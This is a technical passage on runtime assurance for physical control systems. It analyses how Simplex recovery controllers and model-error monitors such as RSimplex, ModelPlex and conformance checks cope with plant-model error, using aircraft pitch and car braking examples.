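This calculation uses u = −Kx, with K as Wang and colleagues print it, because their matrix P fits that sign and not the u = Kx in their text. The fit is almost exact if the second gain is 0.6928, which they give later for one of their recovery controllers, instead of the 0.6828 they give first. This difference in the gain hardly affects the tolerance.

The edge of the ellipse V = 1 is between 2.3 and 5.1 units from steady flight, depending on direction. The tolerance corresponds to 0.73 degrees of elevator at the nearest point and 1.6 degrees at the furthest. Both are modest compared with the 10 degrees the elevator can move either way.

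Wang and colleagues test their design with a simulated physical failure that exceeds this allowance. The failure adds three errors: one of up to 0.6 times the angle of attack, an oscillation of 0.6 degrees, and random noise of up to 0.3 degrees. Together these can reach 0.6|x| + 0.9, which is 2.3 degrees at the nearest point on the edge, about three times the tolerance. The aircraft became unstable when they simulated the failure with only fixed-gain feedback controlling it.

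The constant part of the error, the 0.9, needs separate treatment because the tolerance is nearly zero close to steady flight, where |x| is nearly zero. Even a tiny constant error can stop V falling there. This does no harm if V still falls at the edge of the region, because the state then can't get out. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, prove a theorem for this case that also covers nonlinear plants. They measure the plant's distance from the path that the recovery controller is steering it along, and assume that the controller shrinks this distance at a proportional rate γ. At the edge of the region, where the distance is r, the controller reduces it at a speed of γr. If the model error can increase the distance at a speed of at most d, the plant stays in the region whenever d ≤ γr and eventually settles to within d/γ of the path.

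For the aircraft, the distance can be the square root of V, so r is 1. The recovery controller shrinks this distance by at least 27 per cent a second, and one degree of elevator error can increase it by at most 0.435 a second. The region therefore tolerates any error equivalent to at most 0.27/0.435, or about 0.63, degrees of elevator. Checking the edge point by point raises this limit to about 0.75 degrees. The constant part of the failure can reach 0.9 degrees, so the region fails this test as well.

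These tests are sufficient but not necessary, so an error that fails them may still be safe. This is partly because the calculation assumes the error always pushes in the worst direction. An error that resists pitching, for instance, can be far larger than 0.31|x| and still leave the aircraft stable. The limit is also specific to this V, and a different Lyapunov function can prove stability for larger errors. For this aircraft and controller, every matched error smaller than 0.41|x| leaves the motion stable.

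Beyond that point, the aircraft can lose stability. The smallest constant-gain error that causes this is roughly e = −0.41α − 0.07q, which resembles the effect of loading the aircraft with its weight too far back. In the original model, each degree of angle of attack lowers the pitch rate by 0.40 degrees per second every second, which helps bring the nose back. With the error, each degree raises it by 0.22, and the recovery controller is only just strong enough to hold the nose.

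The gap between the proved limit and the true one is small here, but it can be very large. In *Reachability and Region of Attraction Analysis Applied to GTM Dynamic Flight Envelope*, Pandita, Seiler and Balas estimate the region from which a disturbed aircraft returns to steady flight, using Lyapunov functions to find states that certainly recover and random simulations to find states that don't. They report that the simplest Lyapunov estimate is typically orders of magnitude smaller than the limit from the simulations. If a plant fails a tolerance test, an assessor should therefore ask for a better certificate or more simulation before concluding that the design is unsafe.

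### Recovery often starts where the model is poorest

A tolerance is useful only if the model error stays below it throughout the recovery. The error is likely to be largest at the start. The logic switches near the edge of the recovery region, so the recovery controller usually takes over far from the conditions in which the designers measured the plant. Linear equations become less accurate with distance from those conditions. Replacing the sine of an angle with the angle itself, as the pendulum model does, causes an error of 1.5 per cent at 0.3 radians and 19 per cent at 1 radian. Emergency manoeuvres also tend to use the actuators at full strength, where brakes lock and control surfaces reach their stops.

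Aircraft provide the clearest evidence. Pandita and colleagues note that loss-of-control accidents take aircraft outside the normal flight envelope, where aerodynamic data are poor or missing. Their plant is NASA's Generic Transport Model, a small, remotely piloted jet with two engines. NASA supplied its aerodynamic data as tables, but the method for computing a region needs polynomials, which fit the data well only over a limited range. Pandita and colleagues therefore restricted the fit to angles of attack between 0 and 20 degrees and sideslip angles of up to 10 degrees either way. Any region they compute from this model is reliable only inside those limits, and an aircraft that has lost control may be well outside them. The mathematical simplifications matter much less, since the polynomials for sine and cosine are accurate to within 2.2 per cent up to 45 degrees.

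Crespo, Kenny and colleagues, in *Analysis of Control Strategies for Aircraft Flight Upset Recovery*, studied the same aircraft with a far more detailed simulation that has 278 state variables. The aircraft stalls at an angle of attack between 12 and 14 degrees, where it loses height and rolls without any command from the pilot. Its pitching motion is unstable between 11.9 and 12.8 degrees, and its rolling and yawing motion is unstable from 10.4 to 14.25 degrees and again from 23.85 to 28.4 degrees. A linear model fitted in level cruise captures none of this behaviour. Crespo and colleagues note that linear models have limited value in such conditions, although most mathematical tools for analysing controllers depend on them.

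Cars have a similar problem when their tyres reach the limit of grip. Berrueta and colleagues list this case, along with contact and degraded surfaces, among the conditions in which models are least reliable and data are scarce. They are more hopeful, however, because Simplex needs no proof about the advanced controller, so designers can concentrate their modelling on the recovery behaviour, which they are free to choose. In the rain, their system repeatedly recovered a full-size racing car from an aggressive line at the limits of its handling.

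A gentler recovery reduces the problem but can't remove it, because the recovery starts in whatever state the advanced controller has reached, perhaps with the tyres already sliding. The theorem of Berrueta and colleagues requires the bound on model error to hold everywhere in the region, including such states. Designers can meet this requirement by shrinking the region to the states they have good data for, but that brings back the disadvantage of switching early.

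### How far built-in robustness helps

Simplicity makes a recovery controller more robust to software faults, but not necessarily to errors in the plant model. A short program has fewer places for faults, and engineers can test it exhaustively. Simple controllers are commonly said to be robust, and *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), for example, describes the safety controller in a Simplex system as "robust thanks to its simplicity". But full braking is about as simple as a recovery controller can be, and the table for the braking car shows that it tolerates no shortfall at all.

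The robustness to model error comes from feedback. A feedback controller measures the plant's actual behavior and corrects deviations, whatever their cause. The pitch controller's tolerance of 0.31|x| is an example, and nobody had to design it in. Engineers also measure robustness with *stability margins*. A gain margin of 6 decibels means the plant can respond twice as strongly as the model predicts before the loop becomes unstable. A phase margin of 60 degrees means the response can lag by an extra sixth of a cycle before the loop becomes unstable, at the frequency where the loop is most sensitive to delay by this measure.

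All of Crespo and colleagues' controllers had better margins than these. The simplest used a single set of fixed gains, chosen for level flight at 80 knots with an angle of attack of 4.2 degrees. It followed commands well in normal flight. In a simulated manoeuvre at a higher angle of attack, the aircraft began to oscillate in pitch and became unstable in roll and yaw. The controller also could not stabilise the aircraft in every steady flight condition up to 30 degrees. Its margins applied to the aircraft at 4.2 degrees, and near the stall the aircraft differed from that model by more than those margins allowed.

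A vehicle's response to a command can vary as much between road surfaces. In the models that Mao and colleagues fitted to a few seconds of driving, a given command changed wheel speed seven times as much on grass as on snow. A gain margin of 6 decibels covers only a factor of two.

Crespo and colleagues did find controllers that stabilised the aircraft at every angle of attack from 2 to 30 degrees. These controllers were more complicated than the first one, with three sets of gains, for cruise, stall and post-stall flight, and a rule for moving between them as the angle of attack changed.

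## Detecting model error while the system runs

A test of the plant's state reveals a model error only after the error has pushed the plant towards the edge of the recovery region. By then the recovery controller, designed from the same wrong model, is about to take over. Detecting the error earlier requires monitoring how the state is changing.

Take the aircraft again, with the angle of attack α at 1 degree, the pitch rate q at 1 degree per second and the elevator centred. The plant model predicts that the pitch rate will fall by 0.74 degrees per second every second. If the aircraft has the tail-heavy error described earlier, its pitch rate hardly changes. V is the same in both cases, but the pitch accelerations differ by about 0.74. A *residual* is a signal that estimates this difference. Ideally it would equal the model error itself, the true rate of change of the state minus the predicted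 rate:

σ = dx/dt − (Ax + Bu)

Few sensors measure dx/dt directly, and calculating it from successive readings magnifies their noise. If two pitch-rate readings taken 0.02 seconds apart can each be wrong by 0.01 degrees per second, the calculated rate of change can be wrong by 1 degree per second squared, which is more than the effect of the tail-heavy error. A practical monitor therefore has to smooth the signal.

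### The RSimplex monitor

Wang and colleagues do this in RSimplex, their extension of Simplex to physical failures, with a component they call the uncertainty monitor. It stores a variable z, which has one entry for each state variable, and calculates the residual r from two equations:

r = z + cx

dz/dt = −cr − c(Ax + Bu)

The constant c sets the speed of the filter and is 100 per second in the article's aircraft simulation. The article uses matrices in place of c, which allows more elaborate filters. z starts at −cx, so r starts at zero. In each cycle the monitor reads the state x and the command u, adds cx to z to get r, computes the predicted rate Ax + Bu, and updates z, all without differentiating a measurement.

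The residual follows the model error all the same. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

dr/dt = dz/dt + c dx/dt = c(σ − r)

so r always moves towards σ, and moves faster the further away it is. This is a *low-pass filter*, which lets slow changes through and smooths out fast ones. With c = 100, r covers 63 per cent of a sudden change in 0.01 seconds and 95 per cent in 0.03 seconds. Wang and colleagues prove the general result: the monitor's output equals the low-pass-filtered model error at all times, through any sequence of failures the article allows. The command u affects the true motion and the prediction equally and cancels out, so the result holds whatever the advanced controller commands.

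Even a healthy plant has some model error, so the alarm needs a threshold. The designers assume that the normal error never exceeds l₀|x| + b₀, where b₀ covers errors present even in steady flight and l₀ covers errors that grow with distance from it. They pass this bound through the same filter and use the result as the threshold. If |r| exceeds the threshold, the model error must have exceeded its normal bound at some point, so in theory there are no false alarms. For the aircraft, l₀ is 0.5 and b₀ is 0.75, so the threshold stays close to 0.5|x| + 0.75 as long as the state changes slowly compared with the filter.

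An error can invalidate the Lyapunov proof for the fixed-gain recovery controller without setting off the alarm. In degrees of elevator, the proof allows an error of only 0.31|x|, while the alarm threshold is about 0.33|x| + 0.49. The tail-heavy error stays below the threshold everywhere in the ellipse. At the state in the example above, it produces a residual of about 0.74 against a threshold of 1.46. This is partly because the bounds are loose, since the normal error in the simulation never exceeds 0.31|α| + 0.46. RSimplex depends less on an early alarm because its recovery controller estimates the error and cancels much of it. Anyone who adds this monitor to a fixed-gain controller should compare the threshold with the error that the proof allows.

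### Faults found and missed in simulation

Wang and colleagues first ran the monitor for ten seconds on a healthy simulated aircraft, and the residual stayed below the threshold. In another run, they waited four seconds and then injected the physical failure described earlier, which triples every part of the normal error and makes its oscillation twelve times faster. The residual crossed the threshold almost immediately. They repeated this run 5,000 times with different starting states and failure times, and the monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of the runs. But all these runs used the same failure, so an assessor cannot tell from this figure how long the monitor would take to detect a weaker one.

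In another simulation, the filter hid a failure from the monitor. The normal error was a slow oscillation of 0.2 degrees of elevator, and the failure replaced it with one of 0.6 degrees at 150 cycles per second. The filter, which starts to weaken signals at about 16 cycles per second, cut the failure to 0.06 degrees. The residual was therefore smaller after the failure than before it, and the monitor raised no alarm. A faster filter would let more of the signal through. This missed failure has little effect on the aircraft's motion, because an oscillation that fast changes the pitch rate by only about 0.001 degrees per second. If an undetected failure does drive the state toward the boundary of the recovery region, the ordinary test on that region still triggers a switch, though later.

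The monitor also does not detect software faults. When the advanced controller began issuing random commands, the aircraft became unstable, but the residual stayed below its threshold, as the theorem predicts, because the plant still behaved as modeled. The test on the region has to catch such faults. In a run with the full RSimplex system, the software failed at 0.25 seconds and the logic switched at 0.56 seconds, when the state reached the region's boundary. An engineer can tell the two kinds of failure apart by which test detects them.

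These results assume that the designers know bounds on the model error before and after a failure, that failures do not follow one another too quickly, and that the sensors and actuators do not fail. The last assumption matters most, because the monitor takes x from the sensors and assumes that the actuators carry out u. The simulated sensors also had no noise, so the residual matched the filtered error to within 10⁻¹³, which no real instrument could achieve.

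### Monitors derived from a safety proof

The RSimplex theorem is about the accuracy of a signal and doesn't by itself connect that signal to safety. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) makes that connection by starting from a model that a theorem prover has shown to be safe and deriving from it a formula about two successive measured states. The formula is true only if the model could have produced the second state from the first. For the braking car, suppose the speed is 20 metres per second and the controller commands full braking. A reading of 19.4 metres per second 0.1 seconds later satisfies the formula, but a reading of 19.6 does not. The prover does the difficult work in advance, so the on-board computer only has to evaluate arithmetic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of self-driving cars, contrasts this with online reachability analysis.

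As long as the ModelPlex formula is true at every step, the proof for the model applies to the real run, which means the plant has been safe so far. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with a Simplex monitor and notes that ModelPlex checks compliance with the whole model, not just the safety of the commands.

The guarantee is weaker once the formula is false. If the advanced controller proposes a command that the model doesn't allow, the logic can replace it before it reaches the actuators, but a physical departure from the model has already happened by the time the sensors detect it. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives a recovery theorem for this case. The theorem requires the fallback to take over at the start of the step in which the departure occurred, and the plant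 to follow the model from then on, but a car with weak brakes meets neither condition.

The 2018 article also deals with imprecise sensors. Its simpler monitor accepts two successive readings if some pair of true values, within the sensors' stated error, would fit the model. If the car's speed readings may be wrong by 0.2 metres per second, this monitor accepts a drop of 0.4 metres per second in 0.1 seconds where the model predicts 0.6, because sensor error could explain the difference. It can keep accepting such readings at every step. In Mitsch and Platzer's example with two aircraft, the measured speed of the other aircraft drifts for two steps before the monitor reacts at the third. Their improved monitor carries forward the range of true values that all the readings so far allow. For the car, the gap between the predicted and measured drop in speed grows by 2 metres per second every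 second, and after 0.4 seconds of full braking it is too large for sensor error to explain.

A related approach widens the model until it covers the plant's recorded behaviour. A model is *reachset conformant* if, at every time step, the set of outputs it can reach contains every output the real plant can reach. The plant then cannot produce an output outside the model's reachable set, so a safety proof for the model also holds for the plant. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) keep the designers' equations and calculate how much uncertainty to add to the starting state, the inputs and the equations, seeking the smallest reachable sets that contain all the measurements. These sets can also serve as a monitor, since a new measurement outside them shows that the model is not conformant.

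Such a check looks at each time step separately, so it can accept a sequence that the model cannot produce. In an example from Lützow and colleagues, a single disturbance moves a resting pendulum to an angle of either a or −a, where it stays for the next step. Both angles are reachable at both steps, so the check accepts a record that jumps from a to −a. The stricter *trace conformance* rejects this record because it requires the model to reproduce the whole sequence.

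Data can't establish either relation for every possible run. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that engineers can check conformance only for the samples they have. Lützow and colleagues add a bound on the probability that the model will fail to cover a new run. The bound doesn't assume any particular distribution, but new runs must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so recordings of gentle braking on dry roads do not support it for an emergency stop in the rain.

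### Margins that adapt to past errors

*Adaptive conformal inference* is a statistical method for changing conditions that sets a margin from past prediction errors and adjusts it after every new one. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to h, a function that is negative outside the safe set. At each step, a learned model predicts the next value of h, and the residual is the absolute difference between the predicted and measured values. The controller may choose only a command for which the predicted h is at least the margin.

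The margin is a quantile of the past residuals, chosen so that a fraction δ of them exceed it. In the standard method, the update after each step is

δ(next) = δ + γ(τ − miss)

where τ is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and "miss" is 1 if the latest residual exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.05, one miss lowers δ by as much as nineteen successes raise it. A lower δ means a wider margin. The long-run fraction of misses therefore approaches 5 per cent, even if the plant changes and nobody has a correct model of it.

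This guarantee covers the average miss rate. At ten checks a second, a 5 per cent miss rate allows one miss every two seconds on average, and the method does not limit how severe any miss can be. Wu and colleagues call this "severity-blindness", because the method makes the same correction after a harmless miss as after a catastrophic one. When a miss coincides with a violation of the safety limit, their version increases the correction in proportion to a penalty assigned to the violation. It bounds the long-run average penalty as well as the miss rate. The larger correction still comes after the violation, so their version is better suited to a plant that can briefly leave the safe set and return, such as a room that gets too warm, than to a car approaching a wall.

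Retries also raise the chance that a check will admit an unsafe command from the advanced controller. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a statistical test that admits 5 per cent of unsafe commands. If a learned planner submits unsafe candidates until one passes, and the test errors are independent, the chance of admitting one is 40 per cent after ten candidates and 92 per cent after fifty. They recommend calculating a set of safe commands from the uncertainty about the state, so that repeated proposals do not increase the chance of admitting an unsafe command.

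### False alarms, delay and faulty sensors

Real sensor noise considerably changes the performance of the RSimplex monitor, because the monitor's first equation multiplies any error in the measured state by c. With c = 100, a jump of 0.01 degrees per second in the pitch-rate reading moves the residual by 1, which is above the steady-flight threshold of 0.75. Lowering c to 10 reduces the movement in the residual to 0.1, but the residual then takes 0.3 seconds instead of 0.03 to cover 95 per cent of a sudden change.

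Aircraft manufacturers commonly add a *confirmation time*, during which the residual must stay above the threshold before the alarm sounds. *Turning model-based FDIR theory into practice for aerospace and flight-critical systems* (Zolghadri, 2017) describes how Airbus uses one to detect a runaway, in which a control surface moves without a command. One computer channel commands the actuator. A second channel uses its own sensors to calculate the current the actuator should be receiving, then subtracts this from the measured current to get the residual. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses weak faults.

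Confirmation makes false alarms rarer but slightly delays detection. At 50 checks a second, a residual that crosses the threshold by chance once in 1,000 checks causes a false alarm about every 20 seconds. Requiring three crossings in a row extends that interval to about 230 days if the crossings are independent. Gusts usually last longer than three checks, so the crossings are not independent and the actual interval is shorter. Waiting for two more checks delays the alarm by 0.04 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 0.8 metres.

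Zolghadri also describes a monitor that continually re-estimates how strongly the surface responds to its command. If the estimated response falls to zero, the surface is moving independently of the command. The monitor produced no false alarms in tests on an Airbus actuator bench. It detected faults faster than the monitor in service in eleven of sixteen combinations of fault, speed and test condition, equally fast in four and more slowly in one. It needed about 4.5 times as much computation, but only 0.1 per cent of the flight computer's capacity. Such actuator monitors can detect some of the failures that RSimplex assumes will not occur.

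If the aircraft is near the switching threshold when the failure happens, the logic may also switch to the recovery controller before the monitor raises an alarm. The switching margin covers 0.02 seconds of the worst possible command, and the simulated detections took up to ten times as long.

A faulty sensor can make both tests fail at once. Suppose the angle-of-attack reading drifts slowly until it is half a degree too low. The lasting effect on the residual is only 0.22, well below the alarm threshold. If the true angle is 2.5 degrees and the pitch rate is zero, V is 0.89 and the logic should already have switched, but it calculates V as 0.57 from the false reading. A sudden fault of the same size is easier to detect because the residual jumps to about 50, but the jump dies away within 0.05 seconds, so a confirmation time of 0.1 seconds would filter it out.

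Al-Eryani proves in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) that a monitor can withstand q deliberately corrupted sensors without needless switching only if, after any 2q sensors are removed, the rest still determine the safety-relevant part of the state. Al-Eryani also notes that tuning for fewer false alarms leaves less switching margin.

### Errors that leave no residual

These monitors are *passive*, meaning that they compare the model with whatever motion happens to occur. Their main limit is therefore that they test the model only at states and inputs that have already occurred, even with perfect sensors.

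In the braking car, let p be the fraction of full braking that the controller commands. The model predicts a deceleration of 6p metres per second squared. If the brakes deliver only 4p, the residual is 2p, which is zero while the car cruises without braking. When the gap reaches 35.3 metres, the recovery controller brakes fully and the residual rises to 2. Even an instant alarm is then too late, because a car with these brakes needed to start the recovery at 52 metres.

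Gentle braking earlier in the drive might reveal the fault, depending on its cause. Worn brakes that deliver two-thirds of every command leave a residual of 0.2 metres per second squared at a tenth of full braking, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of a 2 per cent slope. A wet road is even harder to detect, because the tyres may deliver exactly the requested deceleration until they reach their limit of 4. Braking at 3 would then leave no residual. An advanced controller that drives smoothly could therefore go for hours without producing any evidence of how the car would perform in an emergency stop.

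Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any monitor, however it works. Consider the car at a gap of 45 metres, where continuing is safe with good brakes and unsafe with weak ones. Let m be the probability that the monitor allows an unsafe command when the brakes are weak, and f the probability that it refuses to let the car continue when they are good. Let δ measure how different the observations are in the two cases, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

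m + f + δ ≥ 1

If the car has not yet braked, δ is zero, so a monitor that lets 99 per cent of cars with good brakes continue must also let at least 99 per cent of those with weak brakes continue. The proof assumes only that a monitor makes the same decisions when given the same observations, so better software or more training data can't change the result.

The theorem still allows safe operation. Designers can show in advance that the brakes will never be that weak, or allow only commands that are safe in both cases, which here means braking by 52 metres. Wan and colleagues also list switching to a separately certified fallback, but that would not help this car because its fallback relies on the same brakes.

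### Brief test inputs

A monitor can also make δ larger by *probing*, or commanding a small action to see how the plant responds. The car could brake fully for a moment while the obstacle is still far away. If speed readings may be wrong by 0.2 metres per second, the test must last more than 0.4 seconds to tell with certainty whether the brakes can slow the car at 6 metres per second squared or only 4. In that time a car with good brakes loses 2.4 metres per second, or nearly 9 kilometres per hour. The passengers feel a hard jolt, and a following driver may not react in time.

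Smaller errors need longer tests. Distinguishing a braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared from one of 5.8 in the same way would take four seconds, longer than the 3.3 seconds a car with good brakes needs to stop from 20 metres per second. Repeating short tests can average out random noise, but with diminishing returns. For measurements that depend linearly on the unknown quantity and have Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues give an upper limit on δ that grows with the square root of the number of observations, so doubling the limit takes four times as many observations. If no permitted input makes the two cases look different, δ stays at zero however many tests the monitor runs.

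If the car loses too little speed during a braking test, the controller can keep braking, so the test wastes no distance. But to prevent a collision, the test must begin at a gap of at least 52 metres if the brakes slow the car at 4 metres per second squared, and at least 102 metres if the rate is only 2. The designers therefore have to decide in advance how weak the brakes might be.

Some tests are less risky because they take place where a failure does no harm. Pilots move the control surfaces through their full range before take-off, which can reveal a jammed elevator. This check can't show how strongly the elevator will pitch the aircraft, because there is almost no airflow over the tail.

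When a test is impractical, the monitor can still track how much evidence it has. Zolghadri describes checking whether the commands vary enough to support an estimate, and suggests pausing updates when they don't. During a pause, the last estimate describes the plant as it was when the commands last varied. A successful brake test can also go out of date, since a result from dry asphalt gives no information about a wet patch 50 metres further on.

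## Designing a recovery controller for a range of plants

Designers who don't trust a single plant model can prove recovery for every plant within stated limits. For the braking car, they might assume a deceleration between 4 and 8 metres per second squared. Weaker braking is always worse, so a proof for 4 covers the whole range. At 20 metres per second, the logic now switches at a gap of 52 metres, and the car on the wet road stops at the obstacle instead of hitting it at 11.5 metres per second.

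This design reduces performance on dry roads. Braking at its full 6 metres per second squared, the car stops 16.7 metres earlier than necessary. At a gap of 35.3 metres, the advanced controller may drive at only 16.4 metres per second instead of 20. If the sensors can't see an obstacle until it is 50 metres away, the car can never safely exceed 19.6 metres per second. Extending the range of braking decelerations down to 2 metres per second squared to cover snow would lower that limit to 13.9.

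Most plants have no single worst case that a designer can easily identify. An elevator that is too weak may fail to stabilise an aircraft, while one that is too strong may make each correction overshoot. The proof has to cover both extremes and every elevator strength between them.

### One region for every plant in the range

Suppose the aircraft's elevator is θ times as effective as the model predicts. At any given state, the rate of change of V depends linearly on θ, so if V falls at both ends of a range of θ, it also falls everywhere in between. With the recovery controller and the V from the earlier sections, V falls at θ = 0.6 and θ = 4. The ellipse V ≤ 1 is therefore a recovery region for every θ from 0.6 to 4.

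The switching threshold would have to drop from V = 0.81 to V = 0.29, even though the region doesn't change. The advanced controller's commands may now act four times as strongly, so V could rise by 0.71 instead of 0.19 in the 0.02 seconds before the recovery controller takes effect.

*Robust Region-of-Attraction Estimation* (Topcu, Packard and colleagues, 2010) extends this method to nonlinear plants with several unknown parameters. If the equations depend linearly on the parameters, checking the corners of the parameter range is enough. Otherwise, the method encloses the possible equations in a larger, flat-sided set and checks the corners of that set.

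A single Lyapunov function that has to work for every plant may prove only a small region of states recoverable, or none. Topcu and colleagues therefore split the parameter range into cells and find a separate Lyapunov function for each. A state that lies in every cell's region is recoverable for any parameters in the range. In one of their examples, a single function gave no region, and they had to split the range several times before they found one.

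The number of cells can grow quickly. An aircraft pitch model with uncertain mass, centre of gravity and lag between controller and elevator had four unknown parameters and 2,221 cells. Each calculation was simple, and they could run in parallel. The method also requires the parameters to stay constant during the recovery, so it doesn't cover a part that breaks halfway through.

### An ideal model and a margin around it

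The RSimplex recovery controller allows for errors that change over time, and cancels most of the error instead of merely tolerating it. Wang and colleagues give two versions. The simpler one uses the output of the uncertainty monitor, converted here into degrees of elevator, and its command is

u = Kx − ê

where Kx is the ordinary recovery command and ê is the filtered estimate of the model error e.

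The proof compares the real aircraft with an *ideal model*, the plant model under u = Kx with no error. The ideal model's invariant set, Φ, is the ellipse V ≤ 1. Suppose the real and ideal states start from the same point at the switch, and the real state always stays within a distance ε of the ideal one. The designers can then define a smaller set S that lies at least ε inside the edge of Φ, and have the logic switch before the state leaves S. The ideal state starts in S and remains there, so the real state stays in Φ even if it leaves S.

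To find ε, let w be the real state minus the ideal state. Subtracting one set of equations from the other gives

dw/dt = (A + BK)w + B(e − ê)

so only the part of the error that the controller fails to cancel drives the two apart. Let κ be the largest separation that an error of at most one degree can cause, however it varies. For this aircraft, κ is about 0.32 if the filter's speed c is 10 per second and about 0.038 if c is 100.

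Next, suppose the designers know that the error never exceeds L|x| + b, even after a failure. If the ideal state is never more than ρ from steady flight, the real state is never more than ρ + ε from it. The error is then at most L(ρ + ε) + b, and the separation is at most κ times that. Setting ε equal to this limit and solving gives

ε = κ(Lρ + b)/(1 − κL)

provided that κL is less than 1. The argument looks circular, because the bound on the error holds only while the state is inside the safe set. Wang and colleagues resolve this by supposing that the state does leave Φ and considering the first moment it reaches the edge. Until then the bound holds, so the state is still within ε of the ideal one and can't have reached the edge.

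The physical failure described earlier, which made the aircraft unstable under fixed-gain feedback, has L = 0.6 and b = 0.9. With c = 100, ε is about 0.15, which is small compared with the 2.3 units from steady flight to the nearest point on the edge of the ellipse.

These values of κ apply to matched errors, which act in the same place as the elevator. A change in lift that acts directly on the angle of attack is unmatched, because no elevator command cancels it exactly. Wang and colleagues' theorem also covers unmatched errors, but a faster filter can't make their effect arbitrarily small.

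### Correcting the published conditions

Some of the article's printed conditions lack square roots, and anyone who uses them should make the corrections given here. The first condition ensures that S contains at least one state. The article prints ε < 1/λmax(P), where λmax(P) is the largest eigenvalue of P. But the distance from the centre of the ellipse to the nearest point on its edge is 1/√λmax(P), so the corrected condition is

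ε < 1/√λmax(P)

For the aircraft, λmax(P) is 0.184, so the corrected limit on the margin is 2.3, whereas the printed limit is 5.4. A margin of 5.4 would exceed the ellipse's longest radius, which is 5.1.

The second correction concerns ρ. The article prints x'Px/λmin(P), where x is the state at the switch and λmin(P) is the smallest eigenvalue of P. That expression bounds the square of the distance. The corrected value is

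ρ = √(x'Px/λmin(P))

The theorems for both controllers then require

ρ + ε < 1/√λmax(P)

where the article again prints 1/λmax(P). For the monitor-based controller, this is the same as ρ + κb < (1 − κL)/√λmax(P). The later SL1-Simplex article by Mao and colleagues includes the square root of λmax(P), but its formula for ρ still lacks one.

Even when corrected, the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary because it keeps the state inside the largest circle that fits in the ellipse, which is more than twice as long as it is wide. For the aircraft, the condition allows a switch only when V is below 0.21, even if the controller cancels the error perfectly.

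The set S gives a better result. An ellipse V ≤ γ lies at least (1 − √γ)/√λmax(P) inside the edge of Φ, so the recovery is safe from any state with

V ≤ (1 − ε√λmax(P))²

if ε is calculated for the largest ρ in that set. For c = 100 and the failure above, the limit is V ≤ 0.88.

### Fast estimation with L1 adaptive control

The second version of the recovery controller uses *L1 adaptive control*, a method set out in a 2010 book by Cao and Hovakimyan, one of the RSimplex authors. It estimates the error by running a copy of the plant model alongside the plant. The predicted state x̂ and the estimated error σ̂ follow

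dx̂/dt = Ax + Bu + σ̂ − α(x̂ − x)

dσ̂/dt = −Γ(x̂ − x)

The second equation lowers the estimated error when the prediction exceeds the measured state and raises the estimate when the prediction falls below it. The constant α makes old prediction errors decay, and Γ sets how quickly the estimate changes. The algorithm also keeps the estimate σ̂ within the known limits on the error.

A fast estimate responds to noise as well as to real errors, so the controller passes σ̂ through a low-pass filter before subtracting it from the command. According to *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025), this filter separates adaptation from robustness, since it stops high-frequency noise from reaching the actuators and destabilising the plant. Designers can make Γ very large (it is 1,000,000 in the aircraft simulation) and choose the filter's speed separately.

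The estimate still lags slightly behind the error, which adds a term to ε. This term is proportional to 1/√Γ, so making Γ a hundred times larger makes it ten times smaller. The term grows if failures follow each other closely, because the prediction error from one may not have died out before the next. The formula includes the factor 1/(1 − e^(−2αT)), where T is now the minimum time between failures. This factor is 1.16 if αT is 1, but about 50 if αT is 0.01.

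The proof also relies on an unstated assumption. It uses L to bound how fast the error changes over time, although the article defines L only as a bound on how the error changes with the state. An error can be small and still change quickly, as the random noise in the article's simulations does. Designers therefore need a separate bound on the error's rate of change, which the monitor-based controller doesn't need. *Safe Learning and Control with 𝓛1-Adaptation* (Hovakimyan, 2021) lists the error's growth in time among the quantities that need bounds.

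### Software and physical failures in the same run

Wang and colleagues used the L1-based version in the run described earlier. The software failed at 0.25 seconds and issued random commands between −150 and 150 until the logic switched at 0.56 seconds. The first physical failure occurred at 1 second, and a worse one, with L = 2 and b = 4, replaced it at 2 seconds. The state briefly left S after the switch but stayed inside Φ. It followed the ideal trajectory closely and returned to steady flight.

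Both physical failures happened after the switch, so the run shows that the controller can cope with damage during a recovery. It does not show that the controller can start a recovery at the edge of S when the aircraft is already damaged.

The simulated elevator also seems to have had no stops, since no real one could turn 150 degrees. Stops matter because cancelling an error uses up elevator movement. Inside the ellipse, cancelling the first physical failure can take up to 2.9 degrees on top of the 3.1 that the recovery command may need, which a 10-degree elevator can provide. Cancelling the second can take 10.7 degrees by itself, more than that elevator's range. The theorem includes no actuator limit, so designers have to check separately that the elevator can move far enough.

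The braking car shows the same limit. A recovery controller could aim for a steady deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, which takes two-thirds of full braking on a dry road and full braking on a wet one. The car would then follow the same ideal stop on both roads. On a road where the tyres can deliver only 3 metres per second squared, the car would fall short of the target even at full braking, and the controller could not correct the error.

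### Enlarging the region with several controllers

Combining several recovery controllers, as described earlier, can also regain some of the space lost to the margin. Wang and colleagues give the aircraft three monitor-based controllers with different gains and shrink each controller's ellipse by its own margin. In a run with the same failures as before, the state drifted to the edge of the third controller's set. The logic selected that controller, which returned the aircraft to steady flight.

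They then moved the first physical failure forward to 0.6 seconds. This time the monitor detected it before the state reached the edge, so the damage itself triggered the switch.

Jäger and colleagues measured the benefit of a second recovery controller on their delivery robot. One controller had the larger region, and the other recovered faster. They simulated 1,000 runs with each controller alone and 1,000 with both, using the same equations as the proof. With both controllers available, the robot was on average 0.44 metres from its path when the logic took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the single controllers. The largest deviation during any of these recoveries was below the 1-metre limit.

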